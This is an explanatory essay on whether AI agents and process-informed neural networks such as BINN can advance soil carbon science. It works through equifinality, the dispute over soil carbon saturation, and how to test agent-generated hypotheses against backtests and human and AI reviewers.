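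ScIReN also found plausible relationships in the real data. Carbon moved between soil layers faster where the climate was warmer, and soil carbon decayed faster where plants grew more. Fan and colleagues link the faster decay to priming, in which fresh plant material stimulates microbes to break down older carbon. In the one-pool model, an input of 2.2 tonnes instead of 2 would raise the stock from 50 to 55 tonnes. If priming also raised k from 0.04 to 0.042, the stock would reach only about 52 tonnes.

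An error in the input data could produce the same pattern. If the estimated plant input is 20% too high in productive regions, k must be 20% too high for the model to match the measured carbon. An experiment that adds plant material to soil and traces the older carbon could distinguish priming from this kind of error.

### Wrong equations

A process-informed network can only set the values of the parameters in its equations. In CLM5, if the parameters stay the same, doubling the plant input doubles the steady-state stock, so no set of parameter values for a site can produce carbon saturation, the proposed limit on storage that the agents in the Sydney proposal examined. If saturation is real, the network will compensate by giving other parameters the wrong values.

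The steady-state assumption can cause similar distortions. Suppose a farmer began ploughing a field ten years ago, which raised k to 0.05. Plants add 2 tonnes a year, and the stock is now 50 tonnes and falling towards 40. A network that assumes a steady state would calculate a k of 0.04 and miss an annual loss of half a tonne. Xu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that recent changes are small compared with the carbon that soils have stored over thousands of years. That argument is reasonable for a map of total stocks, but less so for the topsoil of a recently ploughed field.

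*Divergent controls of soil organic carbon between observations and process-based models* (2021) reports that existing process-based models also appear to give too much weight to temperature and plant growth, while observations suggest that soil minerals matter more. ScIReN can correct for some of this because clay content is one of its inputs, but it still has to express the effect of minerals through the rates that CLM5 provides.

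### Different parameters that fit the same data

Even when the equations are right, several sets of parameters may fit the measurements equally well, a problem that modellers call equifinality. In the one-pool model, an input of 2 tonnes with a k of 0.04 gives a stock of 50 tonnes, and so does an input of 3 tonnes with a k of 0.06. If a farmer adds another tonne of carbon every year, the stock eventually reaches 75 tonnes in the first version but only 67 in the second. After ten years, though, the two versions predict 58.2 and 57.5 tonnes, a difference that a field trial could easily miss.

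In *Beyond behavioural models*, Van de Broek and Six (2026) studied this problem with artificial data and several versions of a microbial soil model. All the versions could reproduce a soil in steady state. When the researchers doubled the input of organic matter for 100 years, the predictions diverged, and the spread was up to eight times larger for models with more fitted parameters than the data could determine. Even with the most data, they could reliably determine no more than five parameters together. They could reliably estimate the turnover of mineral-associated carbon only with radiocarbon data, which reflect the carbon's age. The limit may be different for CLM5, but BINN estimates 21 parameters from carbon measurements alone.

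BINN deals with equifinality partly by reporting a range for each parameter. The team runs the trained network 100 times with different neurons switched off and records how much the estimates vary. In the artificial data, the true values fell within these ranges at most sites. Adding ecological knowledge can also help. Collart, Gall and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover*, predict microbial rates from DNA data, but the only continuous measurements they can check their model against are of carbon dioxide. They therefore penalise the model for unrealistic behaviour, such as an active microbial population that peaks less than 15 or more than 48 hours after receiving a pulse of glucose. This model outperformed versions without such constraints, although the artificial data followed the same rules.

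An earlier dispute shows how much the choice of model can matter. In 2023 Tao, Luo and others used PRODA to argue that soil carbon storage depends mainly on how efficiently microbes turn the carbon they consume into growth, and much less on carbon input from plants. *Model uncertainty obscures major driver of soil carbon* objected that biases in the analysis could lead to "misleading, model-dependent results", and Tao, Houlton and colleagues published a reply. Xu and colleagues now acknowledge that BINN's findings about soil processes depend on the structure of CLM5 and may need independent confirmation.

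### Where agents compete and where they can help

LLM agents can already do some of the work that process-informed networks require. To build BINN, the team had to rewrite CLM5 in differentiable code. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (2026) describes agents that do this for a land surface model, although the calibration experiment covered only one site and one time step. Agents can also operate finished models. In *AgriManager* (2026), language models choose crops in a simulated 19-year rotation of maize and soybeans, and their choices affect soil carbon. According to Landscape Contractor's *How AI tools can help secure a vital resource*, the Sydney proposal includes using computer models to try out ways of adapting to climate change before testing them in the field. An agent could run a process-based model to do this.

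*legoESM* (2026) combines the two approaches more fully. AI agents directed by scientists built a differentiable model of the Earth system. When its northern soils contained too little carbon, the agents revised both the parameters and the structure of the carbon model until the stocks were realistic. BINN can't change its own structure this way. But because of equifinality, realistic stocks don't show that the new structure is right.

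The approaches are direct alternatives for finding parameter values. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), an LLM calibrates a model of cancer progression by reading what each parameter means, proposing values and revising them based on the errors. For the one-pool model, an LLM could use its general knowledge to start with a low k in a cold soil. This could work well for a model with a few meaningful parameters. It is poorly suited to the tens of thousands of weights in BINN's network, which have no individual meaning, and the slopes are far more useful for fitting them.

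The deeper disagreement is about what holds soil science back. Minasny and his colleagues want agents to suggest new explanations, which may include processes that no current model contains. RAVR and SLSL agree that a neural network cannot supply a missing mechanism, but they see agents mainly as assistants that assemble data and select and calibrate models. They warn that "weak science cannot be rescued by better orchestration". However, agents can write new equations as well as explanations.

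*Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (Lamb, 2026) tested whether agents could improve cloud physics equations, using ten language models. Two of 100 equation sets that agents wrote without supervision predicted rain slightly better than the best conventional scheme after recalibration. This shows that agents can improve on known equations, at least where detailed simulations allow a quick check. Soil researchers would have to check new equations against field data, which are scarce.

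The two approaches also call for different research spending. In the one-pool example, the carbon is on average 25 years old if k is 0.04 and about 17 years old if k is 0.06. Radiocarbon measurements could help determine which value is right, but a debate among agents would provide no new evidence about the carbon's age.

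## The soil carbon demonstration

Minasny and his colleagues chose soil carbon saturation for their demonstration, a hypothesis more than 25 years old that soil scientists still dispute. FoodIngredientsFirst lists by theme the five hypotheses that the agents proposed after reading the literature:

- climate influence
- saturation thresholds
- biological and chemical controls
- interdisciplinary feedback
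- management strategies

These themes are too broad to test. "Climate influence" could mean that warm soils tend to hold less carbon, which most soil scientists would accept, or it could be a precise claim about how rainfall changes the amount of carbon a clay soil can hold, which an experiment could refute. 科学网 describes "interdisciplinary feedback" as feedback across systems, which suggests a physical loop, such as warming that releases soil carbon and so causes more warming, but the phrase might also mean comments between researchers in different fields.

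Human experts and AI reviewers then assessed the hypotheses. FoodIngredientsFirst reports that the results agreed with expert research and went "beyond" what is currently in use. The comparison seems to be with existing machine learning tools, which the article describes as limited to isolated tasks. A carbon map contains no hypotheses, so a system that generates any goes beyond it, even if soil scientists already know of them.

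Neither summary names the language models, lists the papers or gives the exact wording of the hypotheses. Both also omit the number of experts, their scores and whether they knew that AI had written the text. A high score from thirty outside scientists who did not know this would be much stronger evidence than the same score from three people who had helped to choose the papers. The AI reviews need similar detail because agents that share a language model and a set of papers can reach a false consensus, as *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns.

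### Loose carbon and mineral-bound carbon

The saturation hypothesis mainly concerns mineral-associated organic carbon, one of the two forms in which soils hold most of their organic carbon. It sticks to clay and silt, where microbes have more trouble reaching it, and some of it lasts for centuries or millennia. The other form, particulate organic carbon, consists of loose plant fragments that microbes can decompose fairly easily. To separate the two, laboratories typically break up the soil's clumps in water and pass the soil through a very fine sieve, which catches the fragments but lets through the clay and silt with their attached carbon.

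Fine minerals might hold only a limited amount of carbon because their surface area is limited. Once organic molecules cover the best binding sites, new molecules have fewer places to attach, so microbes can consume more of them. Loose fragments of organic matter don't need a mineral surface, which is why peat can contain far more carbon than any clay soil.

In *Global stocks and capacity of mineral-associated soil organic carbon* (2022), a team led by the soil scientist Katerina Georgiou expressed the idea in two equations:

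MOC_max = f₁(amount of fine mineral, type of mineral)

MOC = f₂(MOC_max, climate, vegetation, management, …)

MOC is the mineral-associated carbon a soil holds, and MOC_max is the most its minerals could hold. The difference is the saturation deficit. *The missing number* (RAVR and SLSL, 2026) explains that two soils with the same total carbon can have very different deficits, because one may have much more clay and silt than the other.

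### Estimating the capacity

Nobody can fill a soil with carbon and see when it stops accepting more, so researchers compare many soils. In 1997 the Dutch researcher Jan Hassink noticed that arable soils in the Netherlands had less carbon than similar grassland soils, but about as much in their clay and silt. He took this as a sign that the fine particles were full. He then related the carbon in this fraction to the share of fine particles in soils from temperate and tropical regions:

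C_fine = 4.09 + 0.37 × F

F is the percentage of the soil's mass in particles smaller than 20 micrometres, and C_fine is the carbon in those particles, in grams per kilogram of whole soil, for the top 10 centimetres. Researchers have often used the result as an estimate of how much carbon these particles can hold. If they make up 40% of a soil's mass, the formula gives 4.09 + 14.8, or about 18.9 grams per kilogram. If they now hold 12 grams, the deficit is 6.9 grams. At a bulk density of 1.3 tonnes per cubic metre, the top 10 centimetres of a hectare contain 1,300 tonnes of soil, so the deficit is about 9 tonnes of carbon per hectare.

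The formula is a weak estimate of a maximum because it is an average line, and many of the soils used to derive it held more carbon than it predicts. RAVR and SLSL describe an alternative for Australian soils that follows the upper boundary of the data, meaning the soils with the most mineral-associated carbon for their clay and silt content.

One way to find such a boundary is quantile regression. *Mineral Stabilization Slows Losses of Peatland Carbon Following Long‐Term Drainage for Agriculture* (2026) uses it with a line through the origin, so that a soil without clay or silt has no capacity. For the 95th percentile, the computer chooses the slope b that minimises this sum over all samples:

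Σ w × |m − b·x|

Here m is the measured mineral-associated carbon and x is the clay and silt content. The weight w is 0.95 for samples above the line and 0.05 for those below. A sample above the line counts 19 times as much as one equally far below it, which pushes the line up until roughly 95% of the samples lie beneath it. The peatland researchers also fitted a 99th percentile line, which gives a higher capacity. The method produces a line for any set of samples, even if no limit exists, so the line alone is not evidence of saturation.

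Published capacities differ widely. *Global stocks and capacity of mineral-associated soil organic carbon* puts the maximum at 86 grams of carbon per kilogram of clay and silt. *Revisiting the soil carbon saturation concept to inform a risk index* (2025) applied three regression methods to European farm soils and got different results. One method gave an average of 28.5 grams per kilogram of fine particles. The table applies these figures to the example soil. For simplicity, it assumes a fine share of 40% in every case, although the studies do not all use the same size cutoff for fine particles.

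| Basis of the estimate | Capacity, grams per kilogram of soil | Room left if the soil holds 12 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Hassink's average line | 18.9 | 6.9 |
| Global maximum | 34.4 | 22.4 |
| European average from one method | 11.4 | none |

The same soil could thus be full or less than half full. The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. A global maximum shows how much carbon minerals can hold in the most favourable cases. An estimate from one region's farm soils, often called the effective capacity, shows how much similar soils reach under their present climate and farming. Farmers need the effective capacity because they cannot change the climate.

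Confusing units can cause errors of the same size. The European article originally described all its estimates as converted to grams per kilogram of soil. *Author Correction* (Breure, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) changed this to grams per kilogram of fine fraction. A reader who applied 28.5 to whole soil would think the example soil had room for another 16.5 grams, when by this estimate it is already full.

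In a 2026 paper that RAVR and SLSL summarise, Hu and Viscarra Rossel used machine learning to estimate both mineral-associated carbon and the deficit from mid-infrared spectra. This avoids much of the slow separation work in the laboratory, but the estimated deficit still depends on which capacity the researchers used to calibrate the model.

### The dispute over saturation

Fifteen specialists reviewed the evidence in *Soil Carbon Saturation* (Georgiou, Angers and colleagues, 2025), a year before the demonstration appeared. They treat it as settled that soils differ widely in how much more carbon they could store and that any soil has a finite amount of reactive minerals. They say recent studies differ on whether saturation is important. They also cover the weaknesses of each method for estimating capacity and consider how far the idea of saturation helps predict where soils will gain or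 lose carbon.

Long-term field trials seem the natural place to look for a limit. In the one-pool model from the previous section, the stock settles at I/k. A simple way to add a limit is to let the soil retain a smaller share of the input as it fills up:

dC/dt = I × (1 − C/C_max) − kC

The stock then settles at:

C = I / (k + I/C_max)

With a decay rate of 0.04 and a limit of 100 tonnes per hectare, annual inputs of 2, 4 and 8 tonnes lead to stocks of 33, 50 and 67 tonnes. Without the limit, the stocks would be 50, 100 and 200 tonnes.

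*Soil carbon saturation: concept, evidence and evaluation*, an earlier study, used data from 14 long-term sites to compare models with and without a limit on soil carbon. A model with a limit for the whole soil fitted the combined data best, but a straight line fitted better at four individual sites. A model in which only one of two carbon pools could saturate was not the best fit at any site, although it is closest to the idea that minerals can hold only so much carbon while loose carbon has no such limit. The study concluded that most trials had too narrow a range of inputs to reveal saturation.

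The equation shows why. If the plots in a trial received between 2 and 3 tonnes of carbon a year, their stocks would settle between 33.3 and 42.9 tonnes. At 2.5 tonnes of input, the curve is less than 0.4 tonnes above a straight line between those two points, and ordinary differences between plots would hide a gap that small.

*No detectable upper limit of mineral-associated organic carbon in temperate agricultural soils* (2023) compared a wider range of soils, using 189 samples from Germany's national inventory of farm soils, with total carbon from 5 to 118 grams per kilogram and clay from 3% to 77%. If minerals fill up, mineral-associated carbon should level off in the most carbon-rich soils, but the researchers found no such limit. This seriously challenges the simple version of the hypothesis. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the laboratory separation, because plant fragments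 that pass through the sieve would count as mineral-associated carbon and could hide a plateau.

King and Sokol (2025), in *Soil carbon formation is promoted by saturation deficit and existing mineral-associated carbon*, studied 118 soils from 15 agricultural sites across the United States. A larger saturation deficit promoted the formation of new mineral-associated carbon, as the saturation hypothesis predicts, but so did a larger amount of mineral-associated carbon already in the soil, possibly because organic matter can build up on minerals in several layers, so that existing carbon helps to hold more. *Increased Retention of Litter‐Derived Organic Carbon With Increasing Initial Carbon Content* (2025) also reports that temperate farm soils with more initial carbon retained more of the carbon from plant litter.

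These results do not rule out a limit, but they count against the idea that a mineral surface simply binds new carbon less readily as it fills. Some researchers also look for limits outside the minerals. In *Towards an ecosystem capacity to stabilise organic carbon in soils*, Poeplau, Dechow and colleagues (2024) propose a capacity for the whole ecosystem, with a limit that would depend partly on climate and plant growth.

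### The hypotheses beside earlier research

Each of the agents' five themes had a substantial literature before the demonstration. The two equations from 2022 already contain three of these themes: a mineral maximum, an effect of climate and an effect of management.

*Combinations of soil properties, carbon inputs and climate control the saturation deficit* (Di, Xu and colleagues, 2018) linked the deficit to climate in experiments with 17 years of fertilisation. Later research studied loose and mineral-associated carbon separately. *Global hotspots of particulate organic carbon losses under climate change* (2026) reports that García-Palacios and colleagues compared 155 paired measurements and found that loose carbon predominates in cold regions. It extends the comparison to 3,284 topsoil observations. In its high-emission scenario, loose carbon accounts for about 81% of the carbon that high-latitude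 soils lose by 2100, while mineral-associated carbon shows no clear trend.

That projection comes from a random forest, so it relies on the assumption that soil in a warmer future will resemble soil in warmer places today. The researchers repeated the projection with BINN, the Cornell model, and again found the largest losses at high latitudes. A climate hypothesis that treated soil carbon as one substance would therefore be behind the published research.

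The threshold theme is the saturation hypothesis or a variant of it, so a new contribution would have to explain something that existing versions do not. For example, it could predict the point at which carbon already on the minerals switches from helping to hindering further retention. Such a turning point might reconcile King and Sokol's result with a saturation limit, and researchers could look for it by adding plant material to soils with increasing amounts of mineral-associated carbon.

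Biological explanations of saturation are also familiar. *Biological mechanisms may contribute to soil carbon saturation patterns*, by Craig, Mayes and colleagues, starts from the premise that microbes produce much of the carbon that ends up on minerals. If something such as a lack of nutrients limited the microbes, mineral-associated carbon could level off while much of the mineral surface was still free. A useful hypothesis would include a way to distinguish this from a shortage of mineral surface.

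It would also have to address Tao and Luo's disputed claim about how efficiently microbes turn carbon into growth. King and Sokol found that this efficiency did not promote the formation of mineral-associated carbon. Their experiment measured new carbon on minerals, while Tao and Luo analyzed total storage, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The phrase "biological and chemical controls" covers both positions, so experts on either side could agree with it.

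If the feedback hypothesis concerns warming and soil carbon, it also describes a known process. *Global hotspots of particulate organic carbon losses under climate change* projects that, in the high-emission scenario, soils worldwide will lose a net amount of loose carbon equivalent to 81 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100, or about two years of current human emissions. Minerals can weaken this feedback. Georgiou (2025), in *Limits, controls, and vulnerability of mineral-associated soil organic carbon*, describes how they can make a soil less likely to lose carbon when the climate or land use changes, and the 2026 peatland study reports that they slow carbon losses from drained peat.

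Management is perhaps the best-covered theme. Angst, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking complex soil systems as carbon sinks*, proposed managing several pools of carbon together. The Max Planck Institute for Biogeochemistry's *Minerals and land use determine carbon storage in soils* describes research which found that minerals are the main control on how much mineral-associated organic matter forms and how fast, but that land use and management intensity also matter over short periods. Derrien, Barré and colleagues (2023), in *Current controversies on mechanisms controlling soil carbon storage*, reviewed the disputes with farmers and policymakers in mind.

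A hypothesis about managing soil carbon needs to consider more than the soil's spare capacity to store it. *Revisiting the soil carbon saturation concept to inform a risk index* reports that most farm soils in the European Union are far from saturation, yet it cites an estimate that they lost 0.75% of their carbon between 2009 and 2018. Storage also needs enough plant material and conditions in which the carbon lasts. A hypothesis that named the practice, the soil type and the expected gain could help a farmer, and it could be new even though its theme is old.

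### Competence and novelty

Agreement with experts is good evidence that the system understood the literature but poor evidence that it discovered anything, because a system that only summarised the papers well would agree with experts too.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. An observer starts by considering three possibilities equally likely: the system garbles what it reads, summarises it well, or finds new explanations. Experts would endorse garbled output 20% of the time, good summaries 95% of the time and new explanations 60% of the time, since some true discoveries look wrong at first. After an endorsement, the chance of garbling falls from 33% to 11%, the chance of good summarising rises to 54%, and the chance of discovery barely changes, at 34%.

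*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes limiting each claim about an AI system to what the evidence supports. By that standard, the demonstration supports the claim that agents produced hypotheses on saturation that agreed with expert research, but not yet the claim that they advanced the science.

A defender of the project can reply that reliable synthesis would be valuable even without any discovery. The saturation literature is scattered and its methods are inconsistent, and reviewing it took fifteen specialists. A single unit error can make a saturated soil appear to be at half its capacity. AI can also work much faster than people. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* mentions otto-SR, an agent for systematic reviews whose developers say it did the equivalent of twelve years of work in two days. A soil scientist with a dependable summary of the evidence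 before designing a trial would save weeks and might avoid repeating an old mistake.

This is a good argument for using agents, but a synthesis has to report disagreement as well as consensus. If the agents had written that minerals set a firm limit on carbon storage, many experts would have agreed, and a reader would not have learned about the 189 German samples. Asking experts whether they agree with a text may not reveal such an omission.

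### Controls for each claim

Researchers could test how well the agents synthesize research by withholding the 2025 review by Georgiou and colleagues, giving the agents the studies it covers, and comparing the review they write with the published one. Soil scientists would first list the published review's main findings, disputes and caveats. They would then count how many of these the agents had found, how many they had misreported, and how many figures had the wrong units. The agents would need to use a model trained before May 2025, since a later model's training data might include the review.

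To test for novelty, researchers would first have to find out what the language model could already produce from its training. They could run the agents again without any papers, and separately prompt a single model to list the main controls on soil carbon storage. If both tests produced the same five themes, the papers and the debate among agents would have added little at that level of detail.

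The next step would be to ask about results that the system cannot have seen. Given a model and a set of papers from before 2025, the agents could predict whether each of three factors in King and Sokol's experiment promotes the formation of mineral-associated carbon: the deficit, the carbon already on the minerals and the efficiency of the microbes. A random guess would have a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and three such questions would reduce that to 1 in 512. Agents that know the literature should do better than chance without any new insight, so human specialists with the same papers would need to answer too.

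Researchers can run a similar test on current models by using unpublished results. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem about antibiotic resistance that his team had solved but not yet published. Soil scientists could do the same with a long-term trial if nobody outside its team has seen the final measurements.

Expert and AI reviewers also need something to compare the hypotheses with. *EO-Agents* (2026) describes a system that proposes new combinations of Earth observation data. The researchers mixed its proposals with real combinations they had held back, and AI judges rated the two groups as about equally plausible. Changing the language model kept the ranking of the hypotheses stable but shifted their absolute scores, so a score of 8 out of 10 from an AI reviewer means little by itself. For soil carbon, the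 reviewers could score the agents' five hypotheses together with five written by soil scientists and five plausible ones that experiments had already refuted, without knowing which were which.

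## Whether agents can find new soil knowledge

Minasny and his colleagues expect agents to generate hypotheses that lead to discoveries, while sceptics expect them to recombine what scientists have already published. Some sceptics also doubt that AI can make discoveries by learning directly from soil data. In *Why a mechanistic theory of soils is crucially important*, Baveye (2025) argues that machine learning is unlikely to supply the processes missing from soil models, "except perhaps fortuitously", because it relies on correlations.

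Recombining published findings can also be a form of discovery. Suppose one group of papers shows that a certain grass releases an acid from its roots, and another shows that this acid detaches carbon from minerals. If nobody has connected the two, the prediction that the grass could reduce mineral-associated carbon is new, even though both findings are already published. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) notes that researchers have looked for such links since the 1980s. The prediction may still be wrong, for example if the grass adds more carbon than the acid releases, and only measurements can show whether it is.

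### Proofs and field trials

An example from mathematics shows that AI can produce new knowledge. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859, and there was no published proof for the model to copy.

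Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof has 17 million lines, far more than anyone could check by hand. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. They had confirmed that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one of these checkers needed less than 28 minutes.

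No program can check a soil hypothesis in this way. If an agent proposes that deep-rooted grasses raise mineral-associated carbon in clay subsoils, researchers may have to sow the grass, wait five years and then sample the soil. The checker could go through Alpöge's proof about 95,000 times in that period. Fast checks let an AI system make many attempts and discard the failures, which is impractical with field trials.

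Field trials also give less certain answers than proof checkers do. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one that does not exist. They would get about 8 correct positive results and 4 or 5 false ones. If agents supplied weaker hypotheses, of which only 2 in 100 were true, the same number of trials would produce about 2 correct positives and 5 false ones. Mathematicians can tolerate many bad attempts much better than soil scientists can, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs.

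Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, classify research systems partly by how they can check their claims, from formal proof to open-ended biological and clinical research, where checks are weaker and slower. In their view, the most serious errors occur when a system's claims go beyond what its best check can support. Criticism by other agents does not solve this, even with a better model, because a critic that only reads the text cannot tell whether the experiment was done correctly.

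The contrast is less stark for some soil questions. A laboratory incubation can show within months whether an acid releases carbon from clay, and researchers can test other ideas on existing data or stored samples. Agents would be more useful if they ranked hypotheses partly by how soon someone could refute them. Soil science also has a counterpart to the Lean community's first check, because experts must agree on what a hypothesis means before anyone tests it, and a theme such as "climate influence" would fail that check.

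### Explaining patterns in data

Agents can also look for explanations of measurements. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, tested this ability with 300 tasks from 14 scientific fields. For each task, they turned a mechanism from a published paper into equations, applied the equations to the conditions recorded in an unrelated real dataset, and added noise. The agent received part of the results and had to write a hypothesis that explained them.

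In a soil version of such a task, the agent might see how mineral-associated carbon varies with plant input, clay content, past ploughing and the stage of the trial. The test would use cases the agent had not seen, in which only one of these conditions changes. A second language model reads the agent's hypothesis, without the data, and predicts whether carbon will rise, fall or stay the same. The score is the share of these predictions that match the equations, so it does not depend on how plausible a reviewer finds the hypothesis.

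| Hypothesis given to the second model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Best agent's hypothesis | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypothesis from AI-Scientist-v2 | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, captured part of the mechanism but missed much of it. Xie and colleagues had sorted the tasks by difficulty, using a simple statistical baseline that treats each condition separately. In the easy tasks, this baseline predicted seven to nine of ten comparisons correctly, better than the best agent. In the hard tasks, it predicted at most four of ten, and the agent's 51% suggests some ability to find effects that depend on several conditions at once. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent,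 because putting a mechanism into words loses some accuracy. Agents also had only 30 minutes per task, and the researchers scored missing answers as if the agent had no hypothesis.

AI-Scientist-v2, a system designed for scientific research, used the same language model as the best general-purpose agent but scored lower. AutoDiscovery, another research system, also did worse than that agent on the 40 tasks it attempted. An elaborate research workflow therefore doesn't guarantee better explanations. Giving agents a summary of how the results varied with each condition was more useful. It raised scores by 10 percentage points, evidently because the agents had overlooked patterns in data they already had.

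The test removed the original scientific terms so that agents could not rely on remembered explanations. This makes it a good test of reasoning from data, but an agent used by a soil scientist would also have background knowledge, such as that clay binds carbon and that waterlogging slows decay. That knowledge could raise its score or lead it to a familiar explanation that does not fit the site.

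### Predictions checked against later research

Researchers can backtest a system instead of waiting for new experiments. They give it only papers published before a certain date, record its predictions and compare them with later papers. Investors test trading strategies on past prices in much the same way.

*Sibyl* (2026), presented at a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, applies this method to X-ray binaries, pairs of stars in which a neutron star or black hole draws matter from its companion. A team of agents processed 14,400 papers and made 60 predictions from literature published before 2015. Later papers confirmed 11 of them, or 18%. Another 4 turned out wrong or doubtful, 22 were only partly testable, and nobody had tested the other 23.

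The 18% understates the system's accuracy in one respect, because it counts untested predictions as failures. Of the 15 predictions with a clear outcome, 11 were right. Random guessing between two directions would get at least 11 right about 6% of the time.

But information from after the cutoff had leaked into the material behind four of the confirmed predictions. Without those four, the confirmation rate is 12.5%, and 7 of 11 clear outcomes were right. Guessing would do at least as well about 27% of the time. The system ran on Claude models, whose training text extends well beyond 2015, so some predictions may have drawn on results in that text. The person who reviewed the predictions before the test could also have known the later research. The project had not yet compared the system with random predictions or a human expert. Its results, which the abstract calls preliminary, show that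 the method is workable but are weak evidence that the system can predict later findings.

Mao's backtest includes the missing comparisons. It tests research questions about the atmospheres of planets around other stars, using papers published up to the end of 2020. In one set, each question was whether the result of a randomly chosen paper would hold up, and later papers answered 11% of these. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, wrote a second set after reading a sample of abstracts. Later papers answered 15% of that set, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

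The best method started with a conventional program that looked for contradictions between papers, such as when one detected water on a planet and another did not. GPT-4.1 then turned each contradiction into a precise question. Later papers answered 39% of these questions, and 13% led to a published claim being refuted. When a fixed template replaced the language model, later papers answered 25%. Each method produced 125 questions.

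To check whether GPT-4.1 was recalling later papers from its training, Mao repeated the test with four cutoffs from 2010 to 2024. The model's training ended before the last test period began. Later papers answered 32% of the contradiction-based questions in that period, about the same share as in earlier periods, so memory probably does not explain the advantage.

An answered question shows only that scientists took up the issue and resolved it, not that a hypothesis was correct. Still, the result suggests a practical way to use agents in soil science, where many findings conflict. An obvious example is the German study that found no upper limit on mineral-associated carbon, which disagrees with studies that estimate one. An agent could examine whether differences in soils, laboratory methods or carbon inputs explain the conflicting results, and then look for data that could decide between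 these explanations.

### AI reviewers and human reviewers

When there are no later results to test the hypotheses against, developers often let language models judge them. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared such judgements with those of scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They took the research problem from each scientist's recent paper and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. The scientists rated some of these for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, which produced 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

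AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, with a correlation of at most 0.35 on any measure, where 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judges rated nearly everything as fairly good, including weak ideas that the scientists scored low. They also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 for novelty and the human ones 4.36. Such a bias could make ordinary hypotheses look like discoveries in a system like Co-Scientist, which relies on AI judges to rank its ideas.

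Training can improve AI judges. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted those preferences better than leading AI judges did and more closely than human reviewers agreed with each other. But the model learned what scientists like. The scientists in the study preferred ideas that resembled their own work, and they too could not know which hypotheses were true.

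Human reviewers can also disagree widely, as Mao found when two human raters and five language models judged whether later papers had answered 90 questions. Mao measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 42% of items and would agree on 30% by chance, κ is 0.12 / 0.70, or 0.17. The two human raters also had a κ of 0.17. One of them was not an expert, so two specialists might have agreed more often. The two newest language models had a κ of 0.60 with each other but only 0.21 with the professional raters. Agreement between AI reviewers is therefore poor evidence that a human expert would agree with them.

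Mao also checked whether an AI judge could recognise irrelevant evidence. Given the right papers, GPT-4.1 classified 74% of the questions as addressed by later research. When Mao swapped in papers retrieved for other questions, the figure was still 20%. The judge usually rejected the irrelevant papers, but a reviewer of soil hypotheses with the same error rate would treat many unsupported ideas as supported.

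Language models also rarely propose that something has no effect. Scientists did this in only 0.8% of the papers that Bao and colleagues studied, and every model did it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. This could be a serious weakness in soil research, where a practice that adds no carbon can cost farmers money and distort climate policy. Users can ask agents for hypotheses of no effect, but they would still need to check that there is a reason for each one.

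### Soil data without a theory

Baveye raises a different problem, which is the data that agents would use. The argument appeared in the journal SOIL in December 2025, after a preprint on EGUsphere. For more than 150 years, soil scientists have collected what Baveye calls "theory-free" data, such as colour, particle size and organic matter content. These measurements were quick and suited to classifying and mapping soils. Researchers later used them to estimate processes that the measurements were not designed to capture.

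One example is cation exchange capacity, a measure of how many positively charged nutrients a soil can hold. Laboratories traditionally measure it at a fixed pH of 7 or 8.2 for soil classification, but soil in the field often has a different pH. The result is useful for comparing soils but may be misleading in a model of how nutrients move, and more measurements at the same fixed pH would not correct the error.

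Statistical methods can also find patterns in irrelevant data. Baveye cites studies in which researchers added a painting or a photograph of a colleague to the predictors and obtained stronger statistical patterns. In another case, machine learning produced global maps that showed temperature varying more in deeper soil than near the surface, which makes no physical sense. Scientists could recognise that mistake because they have a theory of how heat moves through soil, but many other soil processes have no such theory.

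Baveye would therefore develop theories first and use them to decide what to measure. In 1907 the physicist Edgar Buckingham worked out a theory of water movement in unsaturated soils. He identified the force with which soil holds water as a key quantity, although nobody could measure it in the field until the first suitable instrument appeared a year later. Baveye recommends a similar approach to viruses that infect soil bacteria. Researchers could model how the viruses affect the decay of organic matter and test the model on one or two kinds of bacteria before spending years on surveys.

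The German carbon study only partly supports this view. Its samples came from a general soil inventory, which would be a low priority under Baveye's argument. But the researchers were testing the saturation hypothesis, so they knew which part of the carbon to separate and measure. Old samples can therefore become valuable when researchers use a theory to choose a new measurement.

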